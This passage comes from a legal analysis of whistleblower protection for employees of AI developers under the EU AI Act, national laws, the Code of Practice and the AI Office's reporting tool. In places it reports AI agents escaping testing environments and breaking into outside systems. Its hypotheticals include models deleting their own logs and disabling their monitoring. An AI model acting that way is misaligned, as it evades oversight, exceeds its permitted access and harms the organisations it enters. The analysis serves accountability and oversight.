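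The engineer seems to have the better case if the national law already contains every remedy she needs and lacks only a reference to the AI Act, which Article 87 then supplies. She might still need a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice to establish this. If she lost, she could try to bring a second lawsuit, against the state, for failing to give effect to EU law. In 2025, Koivula and Koch warned of a possible lag before member states added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws.

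### Four national laws

France had the least to do because its law has protected reports of any violation of EU law since a 2022 reform. Breaches of the AI Act were therefore covered without new legislation. French law also protects reports of threats to the general interest, which could include a dangerous model even if no rule has been broken.

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022, takes a similar approach. It covers failures to comply with a legal obligation, which include breaches of the AI Act, and dangers to any individual's health or safety, which would include some AI risks. Irish workers can report to "prescribed persons", meaning regulators that the government has designated for particular subjects, but Koivula and Koch found in mid-2025 that Ireland had designated none for AI. Workers could instead report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who accepts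 reports on any subject.

The Dutch whistleblower law of 2023 protects two kinds of report. The first is a report of a breach of EU law within the scope of the Directive, and a court would have to decide whether that scope includes what Article 87 adds. The second is a report of wrongdoing that affects the public interest, such as a violation of a statutory rule or a danger to public health or safety. A report that a company had concealed a model's ability to design pathogens would very probably qualify as the second kind, whatever the court decided about Article 87. A missing copyright policy might not be serious enough to qualify.

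Whether national law lists the AI Act matters most in Germany, where the Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 lists the fields and statutes it covers and names the Digital Markets Act separately. The German law predates the AI Act, so its original list could not include it. Unless the list names the AI Act, a breach of that Act has to fit a general category, such as criminal offences, product safety, or finable breaches of rules that protect life or health. An engineer who reports a falsified test for weapons risks could argue that the last category applies, but a colleague who reports an incomplete summary of the training data would find that harder.

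### Models that stay inside the company

Even a perfect national law protects reports of AI Act breaches only where the Act applies, and how far it applies to unreleased models is disputed. Article 2 exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate paragraph exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. AI companies often use their newest models internally before release, for example to write code and run experiments, so an employee may see a danger well before the Act clearly applies.

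The question became urgent in summer 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped testing environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the resulting legal disagreement. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He said the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market, which makes incidents with unreleased models hard to fit within it.

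An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission has compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In its reply to Soares, the Commission went further, saying that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

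By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, considers the harder case of a model that the company never releases. OpenAI's technical report on its incident attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act.

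The text of the Act partly supports both views on whether its duties apply before a model's release. Recital 97 excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It then excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, although a company must comply once it releases one. Article 52, however, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can know this during training, so the duty is hard to reconcile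 with the view that the Act applies only from launch.

The Commission's reading is persuasive for a model that is on its way to the market, because a provider needs to look for dangers before release. It is less persuasive for a model that the company will never supply to anyone, since the Act defines a provider by what it places on the market or puts into service. A model's escape may do serious damage in the EU, but it is hard to regard as supplying a product. The theory about risk assessment avoids some of this difficulty, because it treats the failure to take precautions as the breach, rather than the escape.

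Two researchers at the same company could therefore have different levels of protection. One reports that the company skipped the risk assessment for a model due for release in the spring, and she has a fairly strong claim to protection. The other reports that a model used in the company's own research has been deleting the logs that record its actions. If the model also helps to run a service for customers, recital 97 supports her claim. Otherwise, the danger she reported may be serious but not involve a breach of the AI Act.

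### When the whistleblower is wrong about the law

The second researcher may keep her protection even if the narrow reading of the Act is correct. The test is whether her beliefs about the facts and the law were reasonable when she reported, and the Directive's preamble says that people should not lose protection because of an honest mistake. She can point to the Commission's statement that the duties cover a model's whole life. A court would struggle to call her belief unreasonable when the authority that enforces the Act shares it. If the Court of Justice later ruled that the Act does not cover internal research, her report should stay protected, though a colleague who made the same report after the ruling would have a much weaker case.

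This rule could also help with the German catalogue. Germany's Act protects a whistleblower who had sufficient reason to believe that the Act covered her report, even if it did not. An engineer who had read Article 87 would have a reasonable basis for believing that her report was covered.

Mistakes about what the AI Act requires are harder to assess. Suppose an employee reports that her company trained a model without the AI Office's approval, although the Act requires no such approval. Her mistake looks reasonable if the company's own compliance training told her that approval was required, but a court might well find it unreasonable if she got the idea from a social media post and could easily have checked it. The standard presumably also rises with legal expertise, so an in-house lawyer would get less latitude than a machine-learning engineer. A whistleblower can strengthen her position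 by naming the article she thinks was breached and keeping a copy of whatever persuaded her that it applied.

The reasonable-grounds test protects the person who reports but gives the AI Office no power over a model outside the Act, so a mistaken report may achieve nothing even if the person who made it is protected. The test also does not protect an employee who knows that her company is acting within the law but wants to warn people anyway.

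### Lawful dangers and the Halet judgment

That employee may have to rely on freedom of expression. The leading case is *Halet v Luxembourg*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2023. The court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 27 EU member states.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist sixteen documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, which showed how they kept their taxes low. The arrangements were legal in Luxembourg. The firm dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 because it considered that the documents revealed too little of importance to justify the harm to the firm. The Grand Chamber held by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated his freedom of expression.

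The judges applied six criteria from their earlier case law: whether the whistleblower had other channels, whether the information was authentic, whether he acted in good faith, how strong the public interest in the information was, how much harm the disclosure did, and how severe the penalty was. The court's treatment of the public interest is the most useful part of the judgment for AI employees. It accepted that information can deserve protection if it concerns illegal conduct, legal but reprehensible conduct, or a matter that provokes serious public debate about possible harm. It gave the most weight to illegal conduct and the least to matters of debate.

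The court also accepted Halet's decision to go straight to the press. His employer's tax work was its ordinary, lawful business, so there was no misconduct for his superiors to correct. A researcher who believes her company's whole strategy is too dangerous is in a similar position, because her managers chose that strategy.

Suppose she gives a journalist authentic test results in which an unreleased model repeatedly disables its monitoring, and no rule obliged the company to act on them. She would have a serious argument for protection under *Halet*, because the results bear directly on the open debate among European politicians and the heads of the leading AI companies about whether to slow development down. Her argument would be weaker if she offered only her opinion that the model was dangerous, and weaker still if the documents helped others copy or misuse the model. The court weighs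 the harm to the employer and to third parties, and leaking the details of a dangerous capability could do a great deal of harm.

*Halet* gives her much less security than the Directive would. The Convention binds states, so she has to ask a national court to respect it in her dispute with the company, and can go to the Strasbourg court only after she has lost in the national courts. She gets no presumption that her dismissal was retaliation. The outcome is also hard to predict because it depends on balancing the six criteria. In 2021 a smaller chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled against Halet on the same facts, and he finally won more than ten years after he handed over the documents. A researcher in Paris or Dublin would therefore do better to rely first on the parts of French or Irish law that protect warnings of danger, and to use *Halet* to argue for a generous reading of them.

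## The Code of Practice: Measure 8.3 on risk culture and non-retaliation

Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice describes a company with a healthy risk culture as one that does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law. But this is only an example in a voluntary document, and an earlier draft contained a firmer promise.

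The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Measure 8.3 is in the third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the text. They assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy.

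### A healthy risk culture and its seven examples

Measure 8.3 is part of Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for systemic risk within a company. Under Measure 8.1, Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking that risk. Under Measure 8.2, they give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, they "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate steps so that these people take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

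Signatories promise nothing more than that in Measure 8.3. The measure then lists seven "examples of indicators". Three concern how the company makes decisions: its leaders explain its safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and those who assess the risk have suitable incentives and enough independence. A company that paid its evaluators a bonus for meeting a release date would do badly on incentives. The other four concern speaking up.

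One example is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and are familiar with the framework. Surveys can reveal fear that doesn't show up in a company's records. But the example only describes a survey result and doesn't require companies to run a survey, so a company that expects bad answers can skip it and point to something else.

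Another indicator of a healthy risk culture is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports appropriately. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so replying to a report without examining the risk would not be enough. It is less clear how much use counts as active. Two reports a year may mean that little goes wrong, that engineers settle problems with their managers, or that they are afraid to use the channel.

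Companies can also show a healthy culture by telling workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on their website. Outsiders can check publication more easily than anything else on the list, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, uses this example as a benchmark. Measure 8.3 sets no minimum content for the policy, so a company could match the wording with one that covers only fraud and harassment, as long as it published the policy and reminded workers of it every year.

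### The non-retaliation wording

The last example is "not retaliating in any form" against people who inform the authorities. The Code's open-ended list of forms of retaliation includes termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and the creation of a hostile work environment.

The wording covers "any person" who acquired the information through work-related activities for the Signatory, including employees, contractors, former staff and outside testers, whether or not they work in the EU. It probably excludes job applicants, whom the Directive protects, because they have not yet worked for the company.

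The information must be about systemic risks stemming from the company's models, but the whistleblower does not have to connect it to a rule. A researcher who reports that a model used only inside the company deletes its own logs may have trouble showing a breach of the AI Act. Her report fits this wording fairly well, though, because the drafters intended companies to manage systemic risk during development as well as after release. The wording is narrower than the Directive in that it covers only systemic risks. A data engineer who reports that the published training summary leaves out pirated books can rely on the Directive, but probably not on this Measure, because a copyright problem is hardly a systemic risk.

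A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true but, unlike under the Directive, does not have to judge whether it falls within the scope of the law.

The wording is less clear about whom a whistleblower can tell. It protects people "publishing or providing information" to "competent authorities". The phrase about authorities seems to apply to both verbs, and an earlier draft of the sentence mentioned only authorities. One could read "publishing" as covering disclosure to the press, since people don't normally publish information to an authority, but a whistleblower would be unwise to rely on that reading.

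The wording does not cover a researcher who has told only her manager, although most concerns are first raised with a manager. The examples about surveys and internal channels imply that she should be safe, but none of them mentions punishment.

The list is broad, but its seven items are examples, and "and/or" joins the last two. By contrast, Measure 8.2 states that the resources a company allocates "will include" four kinds, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum. The drafters therefore could have written a binding list for Measure 8.3 but did not. A company's lawyer could argue that speeches by the chief executive and a yearly email about the policy are enough evidence of a healthy culture.

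CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the chapter as committing providers not to retaliate against employees who take concerns about systemic risk to oversight authorities. This summary is stronger and narrower than the chapter's actual wording.

A good reply to the company's lawyer is that, although "and/or" means a company does not have to show every sign of a healthy risk culture, doing the opposite of one can still count against it. A favourable staff survey would hardly prove that a company has a healthy risk culture if it had fired a researcher for talking to the AI Office. The chapter's preamble supports this view, because Signatories accept there that the measures should be read in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

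This is probably the better reading, but it still requires the AI Office to judge a company's culture as a whole. Under a plain promise not to retaliate, the AI Office would only have to establish why one person lost her job. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets all three measures of Commitment 8 and suggests priorities for each, but it treats Measure 8.3 in less depth and provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1.

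### How a commitment became an example

The non-retaliation wording had a higher status before the final text. Three European Commission drafts preceded that text: the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Version | Place in the text | What Signatories would promise |
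|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Measure 19 | To "implement whistleblowing channels" and afford "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities" |
| December 2024 | Commitment 18 | Much the same, "as per Directive (EU) 2019/1937", for companies with more than 50 employees |
| March 2025 | Commitment II.13 | "not retaliating against any worker providing information about systemic risks" to the AI Office or national authorities |
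| July 2025 | Measure 8.3 | To "promote a healthy risk culture", with non-retaliation against "any person" as one example |

The only concrete step in Measure 19 was for companies to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for whistleblower complaints, if one was operating. The drafters left open which parts of the Directive the Code should highlight, and whether extra whistleblowing measures would help companies assess and reduce systemic risk.

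Many participants replied that the Code should repeat the Directive's most important duties. The drafters did so in Commitment 18, which summarised the Directive's rules on confidential channels, response deadlines and retaliation. They encouraged companies with fewer than 50 employees to adopt similar protections. They also proposed six performance indicators:

- a written policy under which employees can report "freely, anonymously, and without fear of retaliation"
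- a description of how the company tells staff and others about the protections and channels
- evidence of awareness campaigns or training at least once a year
- anonymous internal channels specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk
- records of AI-related reports, sorted by type of concern
- records of how quickly the company responded and acted

Some of this went beyond the Directive, which does not itself require anonymous channels. The records would also have helped the AI Office judge whether employees used a channel and whether reports led to action. The final example about internal channels covers the same two points, but no measure specifically requires companies to collect figures on them.

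The third draft dropped performance indicators throughout the Code because some participants had read them as compulsory, which the drafters said they had never intended. On whistleblowing, the drafters cited a more specific concern among participants that a summary of the Directive might diverge from it and create legal ambiguity, although several small companies and civil society groups wanted the Code to mention the Directive. The concern was reasonable, because Commitment 18 applied to companies with more than 50 employees, whereas the Directive requires a reporting channel at companies with 50 or more.

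The drafters therefore moved the reference to the Directive to a proposed recital and wrote Commitment II.13, a separate promise for companies not to retaliate. They based the commitment, which they called "modest", on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk in Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act. That article was a sounder legal basis than Article 87 because the Code exists to help companies meet Articles 53 and 55, while their whistleblowing duties come from national laws.

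The drafters also wanted to help staff at providers with fewer than 50 employees, because participants had complained that the Directive does not apply to those firms. Firms that small generally do not have to set up an internal reporting channel, but the Directive's ban on retaliation applies to firms of any size.

The March draft dealt with risk culture in a separate measure and listed five signs that it was healthy, one of which included rewards for flagging systemic risks internally. The final text merged risk culture and non-retaliation into one measure, and the promise not to retaliate became an example of a healthy risk culture. It describes retaliation more fully and covers "any person" rather than "any worker", but it adds the condition of reasonable grounds and drops the explicit reward for flagging risks. Each year, companies would now tell workers about the company's own whistleblower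 policy rather than the AI Office's mailbox.

The drafters had explained their earlier changes in notes, but the final chapter contains no note on this one. They may have wanted a shorter document, since they cut the safety commitments from sixteen to ten. Commercial pressure may also explain the change. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that after the final text appeared, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, said that "model providers obtained important concessions". Neither statement mentions whistleblowing, so they are weak evidence that companies asked for this change.

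Civil society groups also commented mostly on the Code in general. The Center for AI and Digital Policy complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The human rights organisation WITNESS called the final text a significant step but noted that it was voluntary. The drafters thought existing whistleblower protection was too limited, and on the day of publication they urged the AI Office to open its own reporting channel.

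### What the recital preserves

Measure 8.3 leaves intact all duties under the Directive and the national laws that implement it, read together with Article 87. Samwald and colleagues state this in recital (d), in answer to the possible objection that the final text weakens whistleblower protection.

If a company in Paris dismisses an engineer for reporting that it skipped a risk assessment, it cannot defend itself by showing that the AI Office considers its risk culture healthy, because the Code does not change the engineer's rights under French law.

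But the recital preserves only what the law already provides. Commitment II.13 would have gone further, because it covered information about systemic risk whether or not a company had broken a rule. It would also have been useful in the Code's first year, when Article 87, which the recital cites, did not yet apply.

The recital therefore addresses the criticism that the Code undercuts the Directive, but not the criticism that the drafters gave up a promise that went beyond the Directive. Losing that promise, Commitment II.13, matters less than it may seem, because a company could have broken it without breaking the law. But the company would then have had to explain to the AI Office why it broke an express promise.

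### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. According to the Commission, companies that sign and follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in another way. When it enforces the Act against Signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they adhere to the Code.

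Signing may also reduce a fine, since the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when setting the amount. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies with the Act, for companies that follow official European technical standards. CSET therefore slightly overstates the Code's main benefit by describing it as a presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues write that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

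The first 26 Signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral, as Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission's list (2025). xAI praised the part of the Code that promotes AI safety but called the requirements in other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Since Measure 8.3 is in the chapter that xAI signed, xAI has made the same commitment on whistleblowing as OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, but Article 55 still binds it if it provides a model with systemic risk.

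Those were the companies' positions in the summer of 2025, and the list can change. The Code was still open for signature in September 2026, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a Signatory can withdraw at any time. In July 2026, OpenAI was still presenting its work as aligned with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. A review could restore the separate commitment, but any new text will bind only the companies that agree to it.

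### What happens if a Signatory retaliates

If a Signatory dismisses a tester because she told the AI Office that the company's test for cyberattack skills was far too easy, the AI Office can begin by asking the company for information. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signatories have also agreed to keep track of their processes and key decisions on systemic risk so that they can show on request that they follow the chapter. The AI Office could therefore ask to see the whistleblower policy and any staff surveys, and ask what the company did with internal reports.

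If the answers are poor, the AI Office can conclude that the company is not following the Code and ask it to prove its compliance with the Act in another way. It cannot fine the company for breaching Measure 8.3, only for breaching the Act, for example by failing to assess systemic risk under Article 55 or giving a misleading answer to the AI Office's questions. The easy test is much better evidence of such a failure than the dismissal, which mainly helps the AI Office decide what to investigate.

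The AI Office may not investigate workplace cultures very often. When the Code appeared, its drafters supported a proposal to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and in October 2026 the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. An understaffed regulator will probably investigate dangerous models first.

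Even a successful investigation would not get the tester her job back, because the AI Office has no power to reinstate or compensate her. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, explains that Article 85 lets anyone report a suspected violation within the Office's remit. The tester could therefore complain to the Office herself, but this would lead at best to action against the company.

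She probably cannot sue under the Code either. The company made its promise to the Commission, on a form that a senior executive signed, and she is not a party to it. The Code contains no right to compensation and no rule on who must prove why she was dismissed. A court would also struggle to find an individual right in the non-retaliation wording, which is only one example of a healthy risk culture. She would have a better argument if the company had repeated that wording in its own staff policy, because some national laws may treat such a policy as a promise to employees.

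The rest of the chapter may help the tester more than Measure 8.3 does. To rely on the Directive, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that she is reporting a breach, and Article 55 is brief about what companies must do. The Code, which the Commission has approved, sets this out in detail. Its standards for model evaluations require results to be as accurate as is scientifically possible and to reflect how the model would behave outside the test. If she can show that her company's cyberattack test fell well short of those standards, a court should find it easier to accept that she reasonably believed the company was breaching Article 55.

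## The AI Office's whistleblower tool

In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for an AI Office reporting channel in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted the channel's users to have the same rights as people who report to a national authority, including deadlines for a response, the option of going public and clarity about disclosing trade secrets. They also wanted the Office to publicise the channel and allow anonymous communication through it.

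The Commission opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. AIWI, a support organisation founded by Karl Koch, gave the Office limited advice on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, though it also points out weaknesses. In a 2025 AIWI survey, one employee of a leading AI company wanted a channel where sharing information was certain to be "both authorized and appropriate".

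### From submission to feedback

The tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI company. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The Commission's FAQ, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), also includes former employees and the self-employed. People who work outside the EU can use the tool too.

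The tool covers all providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, but only some AI systems. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide by Latvia's central bank, explains that the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and systems inside a very large online platform or search engine, such as Instagram or Google Search. An employee could therefore use the tool to report a chatbot that her company built on its own model, but staff at a start-up that builds a CV-sorting product on another company's model normally have to go to a national authority. National authorities also supervise some systems that would otherwise fall to the Office, such as those in critical infrastructure, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. If an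 employee reports to the Office when she should have gone to a national authority, AIWI says the Office refers the case to national channels.

The Commission invites reports of possible violations and of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. This invitation is broader than the Directive, which may not protect someone who reports a dangerous activity that breaks no rule.

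Suppose Ines, an evaluator at an AI company in Dublin, learns that her company gave outside testers a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the version it released. On Monday 1 February 2027 she fills in the online form, in any official EU language, attaches two documents and leaves out her name. Pingen gives the deadlines that the Office has set itself:

- **By 10 February** (seven working days), the Office confirms that it has received the report.
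- **By 19 February** (fourteen working days), it tells her whether it is competent to handle the case.
- **By early May** (three months), it tells her what it has done about the report. In exceptional circumstances it can take until early August.

Ines follows all this through a secure inbox, where she can also answer the Office's questions without revealing who she is. This is a big advantage over an anonymous letter, because the Office can ask for details she forgot to include, such as which version of the model the testers received.

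The encryption protects Ines's messages to the Office, but it doesn't stop her employer from monitoring her work devices and email. Koivula and Koch warn that companies may do this, and they advise whistleblowers to use their own devices and email accounts. They consider photographing a work screen with a personal phone, with its Wi-Fi off, generally safer than taking a screenshot.

### Confidentiality and its limits

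Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI, and they need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The Directive imposes confidentiality rules on national authorities but not on the Commission. AIWI says the AI Office is the first EU-level body to commit to the same standard. AIWI adds that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

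These rules cannot stop a company from working out who sent a report. If only four people knew that the testers had received a different version, the company can suspect Ines even if nobody names her.

A company also has a right to defend itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, governs how a model provider facing a possible fine gets access to the Commission's file and how the Commission protects confidential information in it. PPC Land found that the privacy statement for another of the Office's channels, which takes complaints from businesses, says that accused companies can see the file and that documents in it may contain personal data. The Commission keeps those files for ten years. The statement does not govern the whistleblower tool, and the consent rule should keep Ines's name from the company. But the Commission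 can hardly fine a company on evidence it never gets to answer, so Ines should assume when writing her report that her employer may one day read parts of it.

The question is still open for AI systems because the rules for those proceedings are only a draft. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supported the draft's safeguards on access to the file but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

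### The complaint tool and the channel for businesses

The AI Office also runs two channels for people outside the company.

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Channel for downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with a professional connection to the company | Any person or organisation | Businesses whose AI systems use another company's model |
| Subject | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the Office supervises | Only AI systems that the Office supervises | Only the duties on general-purpose models |
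| Anonymous | Yes | No | No |
| How to submit | Online form with secure inbox | Online form | Signed form by email |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the duties on general-purpose models. A parent can use it to complain about a chatbot that pretends to be human, but not about a company that skipped its tests for weapons risks. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about those articles, but only from a business that builds on the model and gives its name. Many firms will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. The whistleblower tool is therefore the only one of the three channels that accepts anonymous reports of Article 55 breaches, and only insiders can use it.

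### What the chairs asked for and what they got

The Office fully met the request for anonymous communication. It also set deadlines, though they are slightly looser than those for national authorities. The law would require an Irish authority to acknowledge Ines's report within seven calendar days, by 8 February, whereas the Office's deadlines rest on its own promise.

The Commission at first warned whistleblowers in its FAQ that the law did not yet protect them if they broke a non-disclosure agreement. The Directive's rules on trade secrets have provided that protection since August 2026.

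The Office has done less to make insiders aware of the tool. It promotes the tool on its website and points insiders to it from its complaint pages. But the final Code dropped the idea of having companies tell their employees about the Office's channel, so an engineer who never visits the Commission's website may not know that the tool exists.

The Office could not grant the last right, to go public, because only the Directive and national law can protect a person who talks to the press.

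### Article 6(4), or Brussels instead of Dublin

Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report a breach to an EU institution, body, office or agency under the same conditions as people who report externally. The provision was in the original 2019 text, so it did not need amending for the AI Office. If Ines's company identifies and dismisses her, she should have the same presumption of retaliation and immunity for breaking confidentiality as if she had written to an Irish authority.

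But Article 6(4) deals only with the whistleblower's protection, not with how the Office must treat her report. The Directive's duties to follow up and give feedback bind only "competent authorities", which it defines as national authorities.

This causes a problem if the Office never answers. Article 15 protects a whistleblower who goes to the press after reporting externally "in accordance with Chapters II and III" and getting no appropriate action in time. Those chapters describe company and national channels. A court might well treat Ines like someone whom a national authority had ignored, since Article 6(4) entitles her to protection under the same conditions. But the wording is unclear, and she would bear the risk.

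Koivula and Koch advised in mid-2025, before the tool existed, that national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection and could refer cases to Brussels. The uncertainty about going public supports their advice, as does Article 20, which requires national authorities to help whistleblowers deal with other authorities that protect them from retaliation. In some countries this help includes certifying that a person qualifies for protection, which would be useful in a dispute over a dismissal. An Irish court will also be more familiar with reports to Irish authorities.

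The objections to the advice are mostly practical. Only the AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so a national authority would need to forward the report to it, which the Directive requires only where EU or national law provides for it. More officials would also handle Ines's information, and some countries don't accept anonymous reports. Many countries have been slow to set up AI supervision. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point under the AI Act, according to 高.

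The advice still seems right for someone who expects her employer to identify her, or who may want to go public later. It is much less convincing for someone who relies mainly on anonymity and wants the report to reach people who understand model evaluations. The Directive does not stop Ines from reporting to both authorities, though more people would then handle her report. If she reports only to the Office, she should keep the acknowledgement and her inbox login, because she would have to prove in court that the anonymous report was hers.

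### What the Office can do with a report

Before 2 August 2026 the Office could read a report but could not force a company to respond to it. Zhang Ying (2026) reports on the Chinese site Huxiu that safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications by its models during tests in May and had let the training continue. An employee could have reported this through the tool at the time, but the Office could not have demanded the logs. According to 高, Brando Benifei of the European Parliament later complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that the models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

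The Office can now start with a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can demand the documents the Act requires a company to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company has to provide, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

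A report like Ines's makes such a request far more useful, because the Office can ask for the settings of both versions of the model rather than for "information on external testing". But a precise request can expose her. If the Office asks for a particular memo that five people have read, the company will guess that one of them has talked to the Office. The Office can reduce that risk by asking for the memo as part of a longer list, though Article 91 does not require this.

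If the documents don't settle whether the company complies, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules let the Commission demand access to the model through programming interfaces, as well as access to its source code, its weights and the computers that run it. An evaluation would help Ines in particular, because the Office could compare the two versions directly instead of relying on her word.

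Article 93 lets the Office require a company to comply with its duties, to restrict a model's availability or to withdraw the model from the market. The Office can also require measures against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

The last step is a fine, which the Commission can impose solely because a company refused a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

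The Office has additional powers over the AI systems it supervises. PPC Land reports that these include inspecting and sealing premises and imposing daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

Ines cannot make the Office use any of these powers, and its feedback may simply be that it will take no action.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The date cannot be 29 August, as some accounts say, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. According to Zhang's article, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed on 29 August that the Office had sent the requests, which may explain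 the later date.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access the companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies, and said that others had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which probably explains the "dozens" of companies in the headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

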